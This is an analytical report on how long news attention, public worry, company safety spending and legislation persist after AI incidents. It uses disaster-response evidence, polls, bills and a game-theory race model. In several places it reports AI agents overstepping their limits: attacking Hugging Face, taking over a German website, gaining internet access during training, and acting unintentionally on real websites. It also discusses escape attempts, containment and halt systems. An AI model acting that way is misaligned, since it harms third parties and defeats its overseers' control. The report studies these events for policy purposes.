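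This may be a sign that attention faded within six weeks, but Congress also takes a recess every August, and in 2026 many members were campaigning. The Senate was away until September 14, and House leaders had just cancelled two weeks of sessions. A researcher could test the two explanations by comparing AI with other issues that Congress had been working on in July. If requests for hearings on those issues also stalled, the recess would be the more likely cause.

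Then new events revived the alarm. On September 4 Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. On September 8 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal agencies access to information about its models.

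Both senators cited the Hugging Face attack, so lawmakers hadn't forgotten it after seven weeks. But *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) suggests that they were also responding to Coxon's resignation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links several bipartisan efforts to public warnings from current and former employees of the two companies. For example, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill to have the government assess AI systems.

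No bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called the danger a "hoax". On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy planned to propose a kill switch that companies would control, because he thought broader legislation was impossible before the November elections. By September 29, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

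Forgetting doesn't explain this failure to act, because senators were still discussing the subject. The two parties couldn't agree on a bill, the president opposed regulation, and there was little time left before the election.

### A voluntary accord and stronger bills

On the day the Senate talks stalled, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In early October, the White House set up a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

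On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines show that officials were still working on the accord after two months, but companies could stop complying without breaking a law.

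The elections on November 3 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which most voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. The poll doesn't show how many of them were thinking about rogue AI systems, because people can oppose a local data center over its noise or its effect on electricity prices.

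By December 4 there were three broad bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would control:

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. It has one Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
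- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. In effect, this would turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Its original version would have stopped states from adding some rules of their own, but the new one would keep stronger state laws.

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 4, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Hashim and colleagues write that Congress had yet to pass federal legislation on these risks, so apparently no binding federal law on advanced AI had followed the July disclosure. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need.

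The proposals had become stronger since July, whereas flood insurance purchases peak soon after a flood and then decline. But introducing a bill takes little effort, so bills measure attention better than they measure protection. The Democrats' election prospects also gave them a reason to write ambitious bills, whether or not concern about the July incident had lasted.

States may act sooner than Congress. In November, California officials proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

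### What the companies changed

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the rules the company has adopted since, including a requirement for safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its intended use.

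On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a delay in training the company's next model.

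| Company | Measure | Temporary or standing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause in some reinforcement learning, announced in August | Temporary, two weeks |
| OpenAI | Pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | Temporary, ended October 1 |
| OpenAI | No live internet access in frontier training, with continual tests of the containment | Standing |
| OpenAI | A central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order | Standing |
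| OpenAI | Safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use to release | Standing |
| Anthropic | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Temporary, a suspension |
| Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks in the next model's main training, to January | Temporary |
| Anthropic | No general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Temporary, until the condition is met |
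| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment |

"Standing" here means only that the measure is part of how the company now works. OpenAI can still change its rules, just as the Interior Department reversed its own reorganisation of offshore drilling. The halt system is the closest to one-off protection, because OpenAI has already built it and probably has little to gain from removing it. Managers may be more tempted to relax the rule that keeps models off the internet, because it could make training and testing less realistic for as long as it applies.

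Some of these measures weren't responses to the July incident. OpenAI's September pause followed a new incident, and Anthropic's October suspension followed the discovery of its own models' behavior. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

A pause can also protect less than its length suggests. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (December 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

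New rules also need staff willing to enforce them. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

### Accountability after AI incidents

Companies often withdraw an AI system after it causes harm, but there is much less evidence that they were monitoring it beforehand. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used software to search reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for signs of measures that appear in European law and in a voluntary American framework. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection.

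In 57.5% of the incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Only 9.4% showed evidence of continuous monitoring. The study doesn't track how long the withdrawals lasted or whether the companies brought the same systems back.

Mumtaz and colleagues classify 77.1% of incidents as failing the European Union's requirement to monitor high-risk AI systems after release. This doesn't mean 77.1% of the companies broke the law, because the EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024 and a news report may not mention monitoring that a company did privately.

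The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the European monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways. More importantly, the study's measure of monitoring included how the incident was detected, so some of the gap follows from the definition.

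The results also can't explain the weak reaction to the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, because the study leaves out malicious misuse.

### Was public concern a spike or a trend?

Americans were becoming more negative about AI before July 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026. Much of this was a return to an earlier level, as the share was 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

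The table gives interview dates rather than publication dates. Pew, for example, interviewed people in June and published its result on September 16. Most of the figures come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 39% say AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 |
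| Pew | June 22–28 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited | About two concerned for each excited person in 2021 |
| Rutgers | July 5–August 1 | 30% angry about AI | 19% in late 2024 |
| Quinnipiac | September | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival | – |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | – |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 17% say AI is extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good | – |

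None of these pollsters asked the same question both shortly before and shortly after the July disclosure. The closest comparison is between surveys by two different pollsters. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in June that 63% of Americans in a Pew survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This suggests that the July incident did not cause a very large, lasting increase in that opinion, but differences between the surveys could hide a change of several points.

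YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rise in concern, based on interviews from September 18 to 21. The September results are high, but part of any rise by then could be the earlier trend continuing rather than an effect of the incident.

If Gallup's figure had kept rising by 8 points a year, it would have gone from 39% in May to about 42% by September without any incident. A comparison of two surveys of about 3,300 people each has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points. So if Gallup had repeated its question in September, only a result of about 44% or more would have suggested an effect beyond the trend. Even that threshold may be too low, because a single year's change is a poor guide to the trend.

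The Rutgers survey could provide a better test. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes interviews with 5,154 adults that began 16 days before the disclosure and continued for 12 days from the day it was made. The researchers could compare answers from the two periods if early and late respondents were otherwise similar. Recruiting people online rather than at random makes that similarity harder to ensure.

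In the same survey, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and summer 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of president in 2025 seems a more likely cause of these shifts than any AI incident.

### What four and a half months can show

Protection often takes longer than this to peak. Firms that narrowly escaped a hurricane held the most extra cash two quarters later, and flood insurance coverage peaks the year after a flood. So even if safety effort at AI companies follows the same pattern, it would be too early to see the decline.

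News coverage and online interest usually fade much faster. Daily counts of news stories, searches and Wikipedia views would show whether attention to the Hugging Face incident halved within days, as it does for most hurricanes. The dates of letters and bills are a poor measure of attention because they depend on when Congress is in session.

New events also kept renewing attention. The July disclosure was followed by the other companies' incidents in August, the news from Germany and Coxon's resignation in September, Anthropic's report in October and the election in November. Later in November, a report that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research caused more alarm.

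Attention can stay high while new events keep occurring, even if the effect of each one fades quickly. Suppose the first incident raises attention by 100 units, and half of any increase disappears each month. If new events add 50 units every month, attention a month later is 50 + 50 = 100, and it stays at 100 for as long as new events continue at that rate.

Gallagher could separate the effects of overlapping floods because thousands of communities flooded in different years. But all these events reached a single Congress within a few months, so nobody can estimate the half-life of its response to the July incident from this record.

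The espionage campaign of November 2025 is closer to a single shock, because the incidents of the next few months drew little attention. Interest in the campaign seems to have faded within about two months, although the only evidence is one commentator's account.

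## How long would attention and safety spending last after an AI warning shot?

If an AI incident as serious as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were not followed by another, news coverage would probably fade within weeks. Extra public worry and company spending on safety might last a few years. If the incident led to a law or a public budget, that could last much longer.

The table gives a forecast for each kind of response. The first four ranges are judgements, each with about an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The last range is a probability.

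| Response | Forecast | Closest disaster evidence | Match with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and online attention | Halves every 1 to 7 days at first | Hurricanes, air crashes | Fair |
| Public worry | Half of the increase gone in 6 to 24 months | Gulf Coast residents after Hurricane Katrina | Weak |
| Voluntary company spending | Half of the increase gone in 1 to 3 years | Firms that narrowly escaped a hurricane, breached firms | Weak |
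| Budget for a new public programme | Half of its value after inflation gone in 5 to 20 years | American health preparedness grants | Very weak |
| Binding law | 60% to 90% chance that most of it is in force after 10 years | Earthquake, offshore drilling and banking laws | Very weak |

The forecast for news attention has the best support, because hurricanes and AI incidents compete for the same readers. Arnold and colleagues fitted a single rate of decline to attention for each hurricane and found a median half-life of about five days, though attention fell faster than that at first. If air crashes are a guide, a deadlier AI incident should draw more readers, but their attention should initially decline just as fast. For the worst crashes, however, García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that a bigger initial burst of attention predicted more readers in the long term. AI incidents may stay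 in the news longer than storms, because a company can keep revealing new details for months.

The worry forecast rests mainly on one survey of people who lived in hurricane-prone areas, whereas most Americans know AI incidents only from the news. But worry about AI has already fallen once. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the share was 36% in late 2024, and YouGov found it rising again after March 2025. Calculating a half-life from the first decline would require knowing what share was worried before 2023. If it was 26%, half of the rise had disappeared in under two years, but if it was 36%, the whole rise had.

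Politics may affect worry about AI as much as time does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed at about 44%, even though both groups lived through the same incidents.

The evidence on company spending is mixed. Firms that narrowly escaped a hurricane had given up half of their extra cash within a year, but breached firms still had higher overhead after a year, and their boards were still adding oversight after two years. An AI company whose own model misbehaves is more like a breached firm, and its competitors are more like the firms that escaped the hurricane.

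The budget and law forecasts are the least reliable. The budget forecast rests on one programme that later emergencies helped to sustain, and the law forecast rests on famous laws, which are more likely than most to have lasted. Even a law that lasts may protect people less than its text suggests if officials postpone its deadlines, as they did for California's hospitals.

### How AI differs from floods and earthquakes

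Most AI safety effort is protection that has to be renewed, because the people who test models need salaries and each new model needs new tests. A company can cut back by giving its testers less time before the next release, without cancelling anything. This makes the shorter durations in the forecast for company spending more likely.

Competition pushes the same way. A homeowner who buys insurance doesn't lose anything to the neighbours, but a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. The prize is worth V and deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, the catastrophe costs each country D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

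deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D

The advantage of going first is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D because a catastrophe hurts both countries equally whoever causes it. A country therefore gains no safety by waiting. An incident would slow the countries down if it persuaded them that AI is less likely to be safe, but not if it only persuaded them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. If I is 30, for example, lowering π from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the prize, V, above which a country deploys from 50 to 75.

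An incident can even speed up the race if each country trusts itself more than its rival. The advantage of going first is then

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Suppose a country thinks it has a 0.6 chance of building safe AI and its rival has a 0.5 chance. If D is 100, the country deploys once the prize exceeds 33, but if an incident convinces it that D is 200, it deploys once the prize exceeds 17. The paper attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

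These results depend on the assumption that if one side waits, the other goes ahead. If each side could check that the other had stopped, waiting would reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that countries have more room to cooperate as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. At a hearing ten weeks after the July disclosure, American senators split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

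Liability law could change the payoffs. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liability falls only on whoever deployed the system, so it doesn't cancel out as D does. In the example with I = 30 and π = 0.6, damages of 50 after a failure would raise the prize needed for deployment from 50 to 83. But liability deters only if the harm is small enough that courts would still operate and the company could still pay.

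Millions of households decide whether to buy flood insurance, so the average across thousands of towns is fairly predictable. But only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI, and one chief executive can end or preserve a large share of all AI safety effort. The forecast for companies is therefore less certain, and their safety effort could last longer or shorter than predicted.

Governments can also act more easily when few companies are involved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, and regulators in several states investigated. Nobody could do the same for deepfakes, because anonymous users had already copied the software thousands of times. By the study's estimate,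 deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed above it for at least 43 months. AI models that anyone can download are likely to be as hard to recall as deepfake software.

The danger from AI also changes faster than the danger from floods. An AI incident from three years ago may have involved a model that nobody uses any more and a flaw that the developer has fixed, so people can be right to give that incident less weight.

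Companies may need more protection even as concern about a particular incident reasonably fades. Suppose that each year, fixes halve the chance of a similar incident, but better models triple the damage it could do. The expected harm would then rise by 50% a year, even as the old incident became a worse guide to the new models.

Finally, three years is a long time in AI. If a company replaces its leading model every six months, a three-year response covers six generations of models. Three years of effort achieves little against a flood risk that lasts for centuries, but it might cover much of a short dangerous period in AI. Rapid development also makes it harder for laws to keep up. American officials took six years to write the well control rule after Deepwater Horizon. Six years would cover twelve generations of models, and a rule that named specific tests could be out of date before it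 took effect.

### When incidents keep coming

In most towns, floods come years apart, but AI companies disclosed new incidents almost every month in 2026. If incidents come quickly enough, each one adds to the attention left over from the last.

Suppose every incident adds one unit of attention, and attention has a half-life of six months. The half-life is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI. If incidents come every T months and the half-life is h months, attention eventually settles into a pattern with

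peak = 1 / (1 − 2^(−T/h))

and a low point one unit below the peak. With an incident every three months, attention moves between 2.4 and 3.4 units. With one every two years, it falls to 0.07 between peaks of 1.07.

The result depends on how the gap between incidents compares with the half-life. If attention halved every month and incidents came every three months, attention would peak at 1.14 units after each incident and fall to only 0.14 before the next. News attention, with a half-life of days, would almost vanish between incidents even at that rate. Worry fades more slowly, so it could build up, but not without limit as it can in the model, because no more than 100% of people can be worried.

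The model also assumes that people react as strongly to the tenth incident as to the first. The table shows attention just after an incident if each incident instead adds 20% less than the one before. Incidents again come every three months.

| Months since the first incident | Same reaction each time | Each reaction 20% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 1.72 |
| 12 | 2.81 | 1.62 |
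| 24 | 3.26 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 3.38 | 0.47 |

If each incident provokes a smaller reaction than the last, attention peaks after nine months, and by the third year it is below its level after the first incident, even though incidents are just as frequent. Someone watching only the first year could easily mistake the attention for lasting concern.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects later shocks to matter less, because by then politicians have taken positions and drafted laws. Evidence from disasters is mixed. Managers stopped building up cash after hurricanes had narrowly missed them twice, but towns bought extra flood insurance after every flood. Reactions to AI incidents haven't steadily weakened so far, since Congress responded much more strongly to the July 2026 attack than to the espionage campaign eight months earlier. People may react less to familiar kinds of incidents but still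 react strongly to new ones.

### More reports need not mean more danger

Even a correct count of incident reports can mislead people about risk. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and what share of the failures people report. Suppose people use an AI system 100 million times in a year, one use in a million causes an incident, and the press reports 20% of incidents. That produces 20 reports. The next year, use triples, the risk per use halves and the press reports 40% of incidents. The number of reports rises to 60, even though each use is half as likely to cause an incident.

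Self-driving cars provide a partial test, because California makes companies report the miles their test cars drive and every collision. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, stayed roughly flat. The number per million miles fell, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.27). There is clearer evidence that the press-based counts barely tracked the official collision reports (correlation 0.12).

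After deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and the Uber car in 2018, incident reports jumped and then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. These reports are a poor measure of how long caution lasts after an AI incident, because they track incidents rather than safety effort. They could have fallen because companies drove less, their cars became safer or journalists lost interest.

If journalists do lose interest, AI will look safer than it is. But press coverage can also overstate the evidence for a danger. Four days after the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a study.

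Other measures matter besides risk per use. In the invented example, incidents rise from 100 to 150, so total harm grows even as each use becomes safer. And if the worry is that a single model could cause a catastrophe, the risk from that model matters much more than the average risk across millions of ordinary tasks.

### Is a warning shot worth waiting for?

Some advocates of halting frontier AI think a warning shot will work only under demanding conditions. It must be likely to happen while there is still time to act, and it must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and want to restrain AI rather than build more of it for defence. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. An AI-designed pandemic, for example, would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI played a part, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines.

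The July 2026 attack clearly met the condition about blame, because OpenAI itself disclosed what its models had done. It probably shocked people less than a deadly incident would have. But these conditions are about whether a response begins, not how long it lasts. A large flood is sudden and frightening, its cause is obvious, and insurance is a ready remedy, yet people respond only for a while.

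*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion page to a book that calls for halting frontier AI development, argues against waiting for one. It says that an AI system capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive would probably come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the people who misused it, or say that a smarter system would have refused to help. Escape attempts might also become more competent so gradually that none of them seemed new. In August 2025, the page described the reaction to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". The bills and investigations of the following year were a stronger response, although Congress hadn't passed any of the bills by December 2026.

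Leicht adds that near misses rarely make national headlines, and that people may learn of AI's role in a disaster too late. When a cyberattack causes a blackout, evidence about how the hackers worked comes much later. This delay is a serious problem under the news forecast, because if attention halved every week, less than 1% would be left after two months. Still, findings can make news themselves, as reports about OpenAI's agents on a German website did in September 2026.

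Others reply that shocks do change policy when proposals are ready. Within five months of Chernobyl in 1986, governments had adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts to draft them and members on both sides of the Cold War. The Dutch likewise had van Veen's plans for closing the estuaries. But readiness isn't always enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency produced only a non-binding action plan.

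AI policy has also moved quickly at times, though mostly through non-binding measures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how experts' warnings in 2023 were followed by a declaration by 28 countries that year and an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The kill switch bill of July 2026 took only two days to appear (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

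The two sides largely agree that people should prepare proposals and explain the danger before the next incident. Preparation doesn't guarantee a sensible response, though. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them.

A more basic objection is that disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians usually survive the first flood or plane crash and can act afterwards, but a single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat it like the threat of war and act before anyone was hurt. The usual precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that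 use this analogy and finds it useful for cautionary lessons, despite frequent criticism that the technologies differ. One such lesson is that governments that recognized early how powerful nuclear weapons would be responded by building them.

People can become more worried about AI without an incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted.

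People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This is evidence against the idea that understanding the danger is enough to make people act, though it matters less if action depends on whether a few leaders understand the danger.

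### What would test the forecasts?

The table lists results that would support or count against each forecast. It would take several surprising cases, not just one, to refute a range that should be wrong about one time in five.

| Response | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| News and online attention | A quarter of the peak or less after two weeks | More than half of the peak after two weeks, without new events |
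| Public worry | Half of the increase gone after 6 to 24 months | The whole increase still there after three years, without new incidents |
| Voluntary company spending | Half of the increase gone after 1 to 3 years | The whole increase still there after three years, with no legal duty to keep it |
| Budget for a new public programme | Half of its value gone after 5 to 20 years | Half gone within two years, or nearly all of it left after 20 |
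| Binding law | Most provisions still in force after ten years | Lawmakers repealing most provisions within five years |

To test the news forecast, researchers need daily figures on the July attack itself. General measures of interest in AI are not enough. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), for example, combines American searches for 20 AI terms into a monthly index. An effect that halves in days could appear and fade between two readings, and a popular new product would also raise the index.

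To test the worry forecast, pollsters would need to ask the same question repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers from about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and a similar number in June and July. Further surveys every few months would show how the trend changed, although new incidents would make it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Pollsters could also track support for action. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. If worry fell by half while that figure barely moved, it would suggest that support for protection lasts longer than worry.

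Company spending is the hardest to check from outside. Companies would have to publish the shares of their staff and computing time that go to safety. A safety budget that rises every year can still mean less protection for each new model if it grows more slowly than the rest of the company. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could record these shares from the start. Without figures from the first year, nobody will be able to tell in 2029 how much of the increase in safety spending is left.
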